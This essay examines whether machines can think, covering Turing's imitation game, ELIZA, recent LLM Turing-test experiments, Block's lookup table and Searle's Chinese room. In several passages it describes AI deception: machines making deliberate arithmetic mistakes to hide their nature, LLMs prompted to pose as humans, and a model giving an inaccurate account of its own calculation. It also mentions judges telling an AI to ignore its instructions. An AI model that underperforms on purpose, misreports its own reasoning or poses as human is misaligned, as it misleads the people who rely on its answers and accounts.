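Meanwhile, formal logic came to be used for checking proofs. Runge (2026) writes in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* that by the autumn of 2026, AI systems had become better than the best human mathematicians at proving results. He pictures such a system as an LLM that decides where to search and uses outside tools such as Lean for verification. Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. This is close to the Missouri program, except that a trained network now presents the proofs.

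On one reading, LLMs count against Newell and Simon's hypothesis because they show that intelligence does not require symbols. An LLM consists of billions of numbers, and its internal workings need not resemble rule-following. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

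On the other reading, training produced a symbol system that nobody designed. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yukang Yang and colleagues gave LLMs short sequences of arbitrary items that follow a pattern such as A-B-A. They found that components in the early layers represent each item by its role in the pattern, whatever the item is. Later components predict which role comes next, and components in still later layers retrieve the item that fills it, which is very like using a variable. But the task is narrow, and a network could use variables for such patterns while doing most of its processing in some other way, as the addition example suggests.

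The second reading is easier to defend once we count everything the system uses. An LLM that writes out intermediate steps, reads them back, and writes programs for a computer to run creates and changes expressions, some of which designate processes the system then carries out. This meets most of Newell and Simon's definition, whatever happens inside the network. Runge's mathematical system works this way, so its success does not refute the claim that symbols are necessary. A network that found equally long and difficult proofs without writing anything down along the way would be much better evidence against that claim, unless someone then found a symbol system inside it.

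## What did Turing propose as a test, and have machines passed it?

Turing proposed to judge machines by their conversation rather than their internal workings, and his proposal became the best-known test in artificial intelligence.

Turing (1950) opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd. So he replaced the question with one about a game.

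### The imitation game

The game has three players: a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in another room and exchanges typed messages with the other two. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, so if asked about his hair he may describe strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does little good because the man can type the same thing. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

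The typed messages hide the machine's body, which Turing considered irrelevant, and the interrogator can bring up almost any subject. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply, after about thirty seconds, is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

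It is not quite clear whom the machine should imitate. Some commentators think it has to pass for a woman, as the man does in the original game. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, finds this unlikely, because a later passage gives the other part to a man and because Turing elsewhere described the machine as pretending to be a man or imitating a brain. Copeland thinks the original game matters because it sets the pass mark. If men fool the interrogator in 40% of games, a machine does well enough if it also fools the interrogator in 40%.

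Turing wanted to allow machines of every design, including ones whose makers could not explain how they worked. He also wanted to exclude people, including any who might one day be grown from a single skin cell. He therefore admitted only digital computers. This restriction is milder than it looks, because a digital computer with enough storage is a universal machine of the kind he described in 1936. If one digital computer can play the game well, any other can too, given enough storage and speed and the right program.

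### Forecasts and other versions

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. That capacity is about half the figure he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and some 6,000 times the figure he gave for the computer then running at Manchester. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

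Turing's 70% was only a prediction of how far machines would have got by 2000, though many people have since treated it as the pass mark. He expected machines to take much longer to pass a searching test. In a BBC discussion in January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a contest with "no questions barred", and Turing replied that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts this exchange in *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, published in IEEE Spectrum.

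The rules were also different in that broadcast, published as Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). A jury replaces the lone interrogator. Each jury judges many times, sometimes with a real man at the other end, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. Turing added that the jurors should not be experts on machines. They question one contestant at a time, which probably makes this version easier for the machine because they cannot compare it side by side with a person.

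Turing's earliest version of the test, in his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", involved only chess. One person works out a machine's moves by following written rules with pencil and paper. A weak player in another room plays against either these moves or another weak player, and tries to tell which. Turing wrote that he had tried something like this himself. The 1950 game is demanding mostly because the questioner can change the subject, which is impossible in chess.

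### Lovelace's objection and the traffic lights

Nearly half of the 1950 paper consists of objections and replies. There are nine objections, including one from Gödel's theorem, one from consciousness, and one from telepathy, for which Turing thought the statistical evidence was overwhelming. (He suggested putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room".)

The most famous objection comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing noted that she did not write that it can do *only* this, though people often quote her as if she had. He thought she was reasonably saying that she had no evidence of originality in the machine. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital computer can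 originate something, Babbage's engine could have too, given enough storage and speed.

Turing also considered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines surprised him often, usually because he had calculated carelessly. He also argued that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume, wrongly, that whoever learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. If that were so, a machine that worked out consequences would never produce anything new. But surprise alone doesn't show originality, since a die also surprises the person who throws it.

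His reply based on learning is much better. The teacher of a learning machine, he wrote, will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so nobody knew how to specify the machine's eventual behaviour. This describes LLMs well. The people who train one could not write the finished program by hand, and when an AI system finds a proof that no mathematician had found, its makers could not have told it what to write. A critic may still credit the people who wrote the training text, but that reasoning casts doubt on human originality too. Turing asked who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed that his teachers planted.

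The argument from informality of behaviour holds that people are not machines because they have no complete set of rules to follow. One rule may tell us to stop at a red traffic light and another to go at green, but a fault could light both together. Stopping may be safest, but that decision could lead to some further difficulty, and no set of rules will cover every case. Turing agreed with this, years before McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker and Dreyfus attacked the whole approach, but he denied that people are therefore not machines. The reasoning seems to be that people would be machines if they had a definite set of rules to live by, and that they are not machines because they have no such rules. This is the same mistake as arguing that Socrates is immortal because he would be mortal if he were a dog, and he is not a dog.

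Turing thought the argument appealed to people partly because they confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. People can be aware of a rule of conduct, such as stopping at red, and can act on it. A law of behaviour is a law of nature about what a body does, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". If the argument is restated in terms of laws of behaviour, it becomes valid, because anything governed by complete laws of behaviour is a machine of some sort, and any such machine is governed by such laws. But nobody knows whether the restated second premise, that no such laws govern people, is true, since failing to find them does not show that there are none. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict what it would do with a new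 number, although it followed exact rules.

### Educating a machine

Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could fill a store of 10⁹ digits in fifty years, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". To speed this up, he suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the first program would be short. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then alter the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought it would be quicker than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

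Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. The machine would become less likely to repeat what it had done shortly before a punishment, and more likely to repeat what it had done before a reward. But a reward or punishment conveys very little information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The teacher therefore also needs a language for telling the machine things.

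One option Turing considered was to build a complete system of logical inference into the machine. If its store contained "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true", the machine could infer that it should do its homework, and it would be built to then start. This is very close to McCarthy's later design. Turing did not commit to this approach. He had tried teaching a simple machine himself, but admitted that his method was "too unorthodox for the experiment to be considered really successful".

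The developers of LLMs adopted Turing's idea of a machine that starts out like a blank notebook, but not his suggestion of building in a system of logic. The network first learns by predicting each word of a text, which gives it more information than rewards do, and rewards come mostly after that stage. The analogy with education is loose, since no child learns to speak by reading billions of pages. Still, Turing expected a learning machine to acquire "human fallibility" without special coaching, and LLMs do make mistakes that nobody programmed.

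### What would passing show?

Turing's text does not support reading his test as a definition of thinking, though Copeland lists several writers who read it that way, among them the philosopher Ned Block and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges. Turing called the game a criterion, and in the 1952 broadcast he said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". He also allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thought that the machine would fail the test. This would be a contradiction if thinking were by definition the ability to pass.

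Copeland thinks that passing the test is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary, just as breathing spontaneously is sufficient but not necessary for being alive. He adds that Turing needed passing to be sufficient only in the actual world. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected that a machine could pass by looking up its replies in an enormous table covering every possible conversation, and that such a machine would not think. Copeland answers that no real computer could store the table and search it in a reasonable time. The example would refute a definition of thinking, which has to hold in every possible case, but it does not refute a claim about actual machines.

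Proudfoot also rejects the definition but makes a different and stronger claim than Copeland does. In "Rethinking Turing's Test" (2013), she draws on a remark in the 1948 report that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. She concludes that Turing took intelligence to be somewhat like colour, in that whether a thing is intelligent depends partly on how it strikes normal observers under suitable conditions. On this view, the interrogators' verdict in an unrestricted game helps make it true that the machine is intelligent.

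The philosopher James Moor made a weaker claim for the test in "An Analysis of the Turing Test" (1976). He argued that passing would be good inductive evidence of thinking, the same kind of evidence we have that other people think. Because the evidence is inductive, we could withdraw the conclusion if we later opened the machine and found a trick.

It is unclear from Turing's writing whether Copeland or Moor reads him correctly. In 1950 he wrote that if a machine plays the game satisfactorily, we need not be troubled by the thought that machines may think in their own way, which suggests that he regarded success as enough to show that a machine thinks. In 1952 he was more careful. To avoid assuming that machines that pass can think, he proposed calling them "Grade A" machines. Moor's reading is the easiest to defend on its merits, because interrogators make mistakes and some very simple programs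 have fooled people.

### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

The first of these programs was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and used fixed patterns to rearrange them into replies. In its best-known script it played a psychotherapist, and if a user mentioned their mother, it could ask to hear more about the family. Some users confided in it, which dismayed Weizenbaum. Researchers now call the tendency to see a mind behind such simple programs the ELIZA effect.

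From 1991 to 2019, programs competed for the Loebner Prize, which went each time to the entry the judges found most humanlike. None won the larger awards reserved for a program that judges could not tell from a person. Stuart Shieber's "Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test" (1994) records that at the first contest, three judges thought a woman answering questions about Shakespeare was a computer. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about him.

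In June 2014, at the Royal Society in London, a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy named Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organizers, using a 30% threshold taken from Turing's forecast, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test, and an article on OpenMind also describes the event as the first pass. Proudfoot denies that the program passed, and she is right by Turing's own scoring, since nobody had shown that men fool interrogators only a third of the time. With only 30 verdicts, the program's true success rate could easily have been 20% or 50%. Posing as a foreign child gave the program an excuse for odd English and missing knowledge, but this was fair because Turing had said that a machine may use "all sorts of tricks".

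### The experiments of Jones and Bergen

Whether a machine could pass the test became a serious question with LLMs. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released results from five-minute games in 2025 and added a longer experiment to the published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Each judge used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the AI's replies were delayed, partly according to their length, so that speed would not give it away. After at most five minutes, the judge chose which witness was human and gave a reason. Many earlier experiments had shown judges one witness at a time, so a judge could err by calling nearly everyone human. Here exactly one witness was human, so random guessing would be right half the time.

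The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, with an average age of 21, and 158 people with an average age of 39 from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a human witness. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

Jones and Bergen preregistered the experiments, publicly recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not change them to fit the results. Their main hypothesis was that judges would do no better than chance against the best systems. Inattentive judges would produce the same result, so the experiment also included ELIZA. If judges could identify the human when the other witness was ELIZA, the game could detect a machine.

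The LLMs received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the LLM that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also gave the rules, recent news and some details that the human players would know. The persona prompt added an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven LLMs. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the AI system for the human.

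| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The evidence for GPT-4.5 with a persona is very strong, because judges in both groups chose it over the real person significantly more often than chance would predict. The evidence for LLaMa is weaker, because it rests partly on not finding a difference from chance. Undergraduates chose LLaMa over the person in 45% of 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. They may therefore have been better than chance at identifying the person, but the experiment was too small to detect it.

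In a third experiment, with 205 participants from Prolific, Jones and Bergen tripled the length of each game to 15 minutes and let nobody end one early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Over 396 games, judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The extra ten minutes helped judges identify ELIZA but apparently not the LLMs.

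Turing's forecast for the year 2000 required judges to be wrong at least 30% of the time. Across the two groups combined, both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met that standard even with the basic prompt. The forecast was a low bar, since ELIZA, a design from 1966, came within three points of it with the Prolific judges, who were right about 73% of the time. Turing also greatly underestimated the storage needed, at least for the method that eventually worked. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 binary digits each fill about 6,500 times the capacity he had in mind.

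The persona systems also did well by the standard Turing set for the game itself. Jones and Bergen did not run his comparison with a man and a woman, but a machine that judges choose as the human at least half the time would meet that standard unless men fool interrogators in more than half of their games.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which suggests they could tell the two witnesses apart quite well but drew the wrong conclusion. Someone who knew this could reverse every verdict and be right 73% of the time. The judges never learned whether they had been right, so they could not correct themselves. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, and that a machine can be better than most people at seeming human, just as it can be better at writing poetry. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 passed, but it does not show that judges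 would keep choosing wrongly if they learned their results.

### Intelligence or humanlikeness?

Turing imagined interrogators who asked about sonnets, sums and chess. In the five-minute games, judges made small talk in 61% of cases and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's style of writing, such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation. Some of the most accurate verdicts relied on the witness's ignorance, as when a judge decided that a witness was human because it did not know something that any AI would know. In 1991, the same reasoning led a judge to mistake the Shakespeare expert for a machine.

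Bergen concludes, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". The win rates support him because they don't track ability as a measure of intelligence should. GPT-4o can write programs and explain the theorems of Gödel and Turing, while ELIZA can only rearrange sentences, yet judges picked the two as human about equally often. Some picked ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Adding a few lines about slang and shyness to GPT-4.5's prompt doubled its win rate without improving its reasoning.

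These results don't refute Copeland, who claims only that whatever passes the test thinks, so GPT-4o's failure doesn't count against him. A counterexample would be a system that passes without thinking, and people who deny that LLMs think will say that GPT-4.5 is one. His defenders can reasonably answer that a few minutes of small talk is not the game with "no questions barred" that Turing discussed with Newman, but then they can't use these results to establish that a machine thinks. On Moor's view the results are some evidence of intelligence, since a witness has to understand a good deal to keep up any conversation, but what such systems can do when they aren't imitating a person is now much better evidence.

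Robert French argued in 1990 that the test can detect only human intelligence, not intelligence in general. His "Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test" describes an island where the only flying things are seagulls. The islanders decide that a machine can fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes can fly, but helicopters and bats fail even though they fly too. French thought Turing's test had the same flaw, and he proposed questions that only humans would answer in the usual way, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" is for a breakfast cereal or "Flugly" for a glamorous film star. People roughly agree about such things because of the many associations they have picked up by living in human bodies and a shared culture. An interrogator could poll the public beforehand and see which witness gives the usual ratings. French argued that only a machine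 that had experienced the world as we do could pass.

French was right that the test is about being human, and the results of Jones and Bergen are good evidence for it. His claim that some associations can come only from living a human life looks much weaker. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective that judges asked, probably because the training data contain so much writing about what it is like to fall in love or feel the wind. LLMs have apparently learned many of these associations from text. French partly anticipated this, since by 2012 he thought that enormous records of human life might let a machine answer his questions. But the judges did not use polled ratings of invented cereal names, so these experiments did not test his own method.

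### Longer games and better judges

It is unclear how much a harder test would change the result. In two earlier three-party experiments that Jones and Bergen cite, which used older LLMs, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. One of these experiments followed Turing's instructions closely, set no time limit, and tested GPT-4 Turbo. The extra time may not explain the difference, because the model and the prompt were different too, and the 15-minute experiment gives no sign that longer games help judges identify a machine with a good persona. Nobody has yet run a comparable trial lasting hours.

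Expert judges are the more promising change. Judges who said they knew more about LLMs or used chatbots more often did no better than the rest, but they were ordinary participants, and none had practised with feedback. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried standard tricks, such as telling an AI system to ignore its instructions. Few judges did this, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway. If experts did catch the machine this way, that would be useful to anyone worried about impostors online, but it would be little evidence of whether the machine can think. Responding sensibly to a string of random letters does not show much intelligence, which may be why Turing wanted jurors who were not experts on machines.

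A 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, about whether a machine will pass the test by 2029, has stricter terms. Three judges each interview a computer and three people, for two hours apiece. Unlike a five-minute conversation, this leaves time to follow a line of argument, or to teach the witness something new and return to it later. The machine must still pretend to be human. In 1950 this was a small handicap, because a computer that could talk at all would have been astonishing and would only have needed to make a few deliberate arithmetic mistakes. A current system has to hide most of what it knows for two hours, and a more capable system has to hide more. Judges could assess its intelligence better by letting it answer as well as it can, but that would no longer be Turing's test.

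## Could a machine behave intelligently without being intelligent?

In 1956 Shannon and McCarthy briefly described a machine that looks up its replies in a table. In 1981 Ned Block developed the idea into a full argument that this very simple kind of program could talk like an intelligent being without being intelligent. John Searle had gone further in 1980 with his Chinese room argument, which he used to claim that no program, however complex, is enough for understanding.

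### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is finite because English has finitely many words and people type at a limited speed. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

The machine stores this list and does nothing except look up replies in it. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

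Block argues against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He chose this definition because it avoids the usual objections to defining mental states by behaviour. For example, someone who is paralysed or playing dumb still has the capacity.

1. A machine could have a stored, sensible reply for every conversation of up to an hour.
2. Such a machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a judge types in that hour.
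3. Such a machine is not intelligent.
4. Therefore the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

The same reasoning applies to a test of any fixed length. A critic might demand a test of unlimited length, but no person would live long enough to pass it either.

Block supports the third premise by pointing out that if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who sees only one of the boards will take him for a genius. Block thinks the machine would be no more intelligent even if the same table had come into being by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because looking things up is too simple a process.

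A machine that could learn and solve problems would be intelligent in its own right, even though it was programmed, just as people are, however much they owe to their parents. An intelligent machine also need not work as we do. Block allows that Martians whose minds run on quite different principles could be intelligent, provided their processing has a certain "richness". He admits that he cannot define this richness, but his argument doesn't depend on a definition. In the same way, we can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better one.

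### The size of the table

If the two parties choose from 20,000 words and type 300 words between them, they can produce 20,000³⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10¹²⁹⁰. Most are gibberish. In ordinary English, the earlier words limit the next one, so each word carries only about five bits of information, as if the writer were choosing among 32 equally likely words. That still leaves more than 10⁴⁵⁰ conversations. A smaller table would store one reply to each thing the judge might type, so the number of entries would depend only on the judge's words. If the judge types half of the 300 words, that table needs more than 10²²⁵ entries.

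The computer scientist Stuart Shieber compared such numbers with the storage capacity of the universe and found that the table would not fit. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) gives a deliberately generous limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits and a better estimate, based on work in quantum gravity, of about 10¹²⁰.

Block had foreseen this objection, and had himself estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is challenging a definition of intelligence. Shieber accepts this but argues that passing the Turing test can still be overwhelming evidence that an actual machine does not work by lookup.

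A small table could hold replies to all the questions a judge asks, but if the judge chooses them at random, the machine's makers do not know which replies to store. If a machine can reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning, the probability that it replies sensibly to more than three-quarters of k lines chosen at random is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for k = 100 and 1 in 10²⁷ for k = 1,000. A machine that achieves such a score can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of all possible lines of questioning, including those that nobody tried. Once the lines of questioning are long enough, storing replies to half of them is as impossible as storing replies to them all.

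The questioning does not have to be very long. A store of 10²⁰⁰ bits is too small once the questions carry about 670 bits of information, which takes roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. For the estimate of 10¹²⁰ bits, 80 words are enough. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the judge would need about 800 words.

Real judges do not choose their questions at random. In Jones and Bergen's experiments most of them made small talk, where a table of stock replies would work much better than in the wide-ranging conversations Shieber has in mind. His calculation also rules out only memorization. ELIZA's program was about 200 lines long, so being small does not make a program intelligent. Shieber still has to assume that anything that can reply sensibly at such length, without an enormous store of replies, is intelligent. He claims only to have answered Block's counterexample,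 not to have proved this assumption.

The best reason to believe that a compact program able to converse about anything would be intelligent is that its behaviour is hard to explain otherwise. We would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson describes this argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He finds it extremely interesting but does not endorse it, since it seems to imply that one of two programs with identical behaviour has a mind because it is smaller.

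That consequence is less strange if size is only a clue to how a program works. A student might correctly multiply a thousand pairs of large numbers, chosen by someone else, using a single page of notes. The answers would not fit on the page, so the student must have a method. The shortness of the notes is only evidence that the student has this skill.

Aaronson instead uses the lookup table to argue that no theorem about what is computable can show that machines must fail the Turing test. For any test of fixed length, the table is finite, so some program can pass. Anyone who thinks machines must fail has to argue that any such program would need impossibly large resources, and nobody knows how to prove that.

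### Are LLMs lookup tables?

The parameters of LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the LLMs that Jones and Bergen tested, fill about 6.5 × 10¹² bits. At five bits per word, the number of ways a judge could begin a conversation exceeds that number of bits within nine words. An LLM therefore cannot be a table of whole conversations. It has to compress what it learned and apply it to remarks that were not in its training data.

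Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this on a small scale in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a network of the same general type on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. In one version, they left out every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, and the network still almost always chose legal moves in such games. The researchers could also read the board position from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, its choice of moves changed to match.

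LLMs do memorize some things. They can recite famous passages, and a good answer to a well-known examination question may be close to a copy. Block himself suggested that a hybrid of stored conversations and ELIZA's tricks might do as well in the Turing test as most people. His argument is therefore a reason to ask whether a machine worked out an impressive answer or repeated somebody else's. Tasks that nobody has done before are the best way to tell. An AI system that proves an open conjecture cannot be repeating a stored proof, because nobody had proved it before.

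### The Chinese room

Block objected to one kind of program, and he thought that some other systems that work by manipulating symbols are intelligent. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, objected to what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. People answer no when asked whether he ate the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention it, and Schank's program could give such answers too.

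Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He has rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes and for passing out certain symbols in response to others. Unknown to him, the batches contain background information, a story and questions about the story, and the symbols he passes out are answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he does everything that a computer running these rules as a program would do, Searle concludes that the computer would not understand Chinese either.

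Searle later set out the general argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as a derivation from axioms. It goes roughly like this.

1. Programs are syntactic: they operate on symbols only according to their form.
2. Minds have semantics: thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax alone is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

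Searle used the Chinese room to support the third step. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that do.

According to the systems reply, Searle in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. On this view, Searle himself does not understand Chinese, but it does not follow that nothing in the room does.

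Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. But this argument needs another inference of the same kind, that if a man does not understand something, no system within him does. Such inferences are not reliable in general. In Turing's 1948 experiment, a person worked out chess moves from written rules. Somebody could follow rules like these without learning that they were about chess, and a game of chess would still take place.

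Playing chess is not the same as understanding, and Searle fairly objected that his critics credited the system with understanding only because it gave the right answers. Whether right answers are enough was the point in dispute. The systems reply therefore shows that the Chinese room example does not establish the third step, but it does not show that the step is false.

Relying on intuition about such a system is also risky. A man running LLaMa-3.1-405B by hand, at one multiplication or addition per second, would need about 26,000 years to produce each word or piece of a word. Few people have reliable intuitions about what a process on that scale could or could not understand.

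The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections to real hamburgers. Searle responded that this already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he sends out move the legs. He doesn't know this and understands no more than before. The robot reply does concede Searle's first point, but in his second he again looks for understanding in the man, so it does little against someone who combines the robot reply with the systems reply.

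In the brain simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes and had the man open and close valves according to the rules. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies only the pattern of firing and lacks the brain's causal power to produce understanding. But no single neuron understands Chinese either, so not finding understanding in the valves does little to show that the whole system lacks it.

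Searle also remarked that a simulated fire burns nothing down. But a simulated calculation gives a real answer, so people who think that understanding consists in processing information will expect simulated understanding to be real too. Searle expected it to be no more real than the simulated fire. He left it to science to find out which other materials have the brain's powers, and compared this to asking whether photosynthesis could work with a different chemistry.

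### Do LLMs understand?

Searle's argument would apply to LLMs, since they are programs too. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen dispute the idea that such a program's words must be meaningless in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). A person who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still use the word "elm" to talk about elms, because they got the word from other people who used it for those trees. LLMs also got their words from people, so their words may refer in the same way. This is a good reply to the claim that only the users supply the meaning, but it does not show that LLMs understand their words, since a person can refer to elms while understanding very little about them.

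In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a much stronger conclusion, that LLMs have understanding, knowledge and beliefs. They argue that LLMs literally answer questions and make suggestions. Answering a question normally requires understanding and knowledge, and knowledge requires belief. They don't think LLMs' mistakes undermine this conclusion, since people make mistakes too, and they deliberately leave consciousness out of the argument.

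Block's machine would also appear to answer questions, so behaviour alone cannot support this argument. The case for LLMs is stronger because they are too small to be lookup tables of every possible conversation, and because experiments like the one with Othello find internal states that track what the symbols describe. A critic can still insist that an internal model of a board is only more syntax, but must then explain what else a person has. Searle's term "causal powers" so far names this extra ingredient without explaining it.

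### Turing on consciousness

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. Turing called this the argument from consciousness in his 1950 paper. He replied that, taken to the extreme, it means one can be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine, and can know that another person thinks only by being that person. Rather than argue about this forever, he wrote, people usually keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

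Turing then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering like this. He did not deny that consciousness was mysterious, but he did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

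Searle replied to a similar argument about other minds that the problem is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. This does not refute Turing's point, which was about evidence. But our evidence about other people includes more than their conversation, since they have bodies and brains like ours. Searle mentions the same kind of similarity as a reason for attributing mental states to dogs and apes. LLMs lack this similarity, and their conversation is weaker evidence of feeling than Turing could have expected. They learned from vast amounts of human writing about feelings, so they would probably talk about feelings convincingly whether or not they had any.

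### Intelligence, understanding and experience

Jefferson's demand conflates intelligence, understanding and consciousness. A system is intelligent if it can reason and solve problems over a wide range, by some process better than looking up answers. It understands if it grasps what its words or symbols are about. It is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, a definition that Campero, Shiller and colleagues, in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), adopt from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. The feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate are examples of conscious experience.

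The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a program might create understanding without consciousness, and that a robot might be conscious without understanding language. Searle closely connected understanding and consciousness, but one can accept that LLMs understand without accepting that they feel anything.

Block now makes a similar distinction himself. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (*Nature*, 2026), Seth, Block and Tononi argue that intelligence is not enough for subjective experience. They also challenge computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, and appeal to theories on which consciousness depends on what a system is made of. They conclude that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should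 treat it as not conscious by default.

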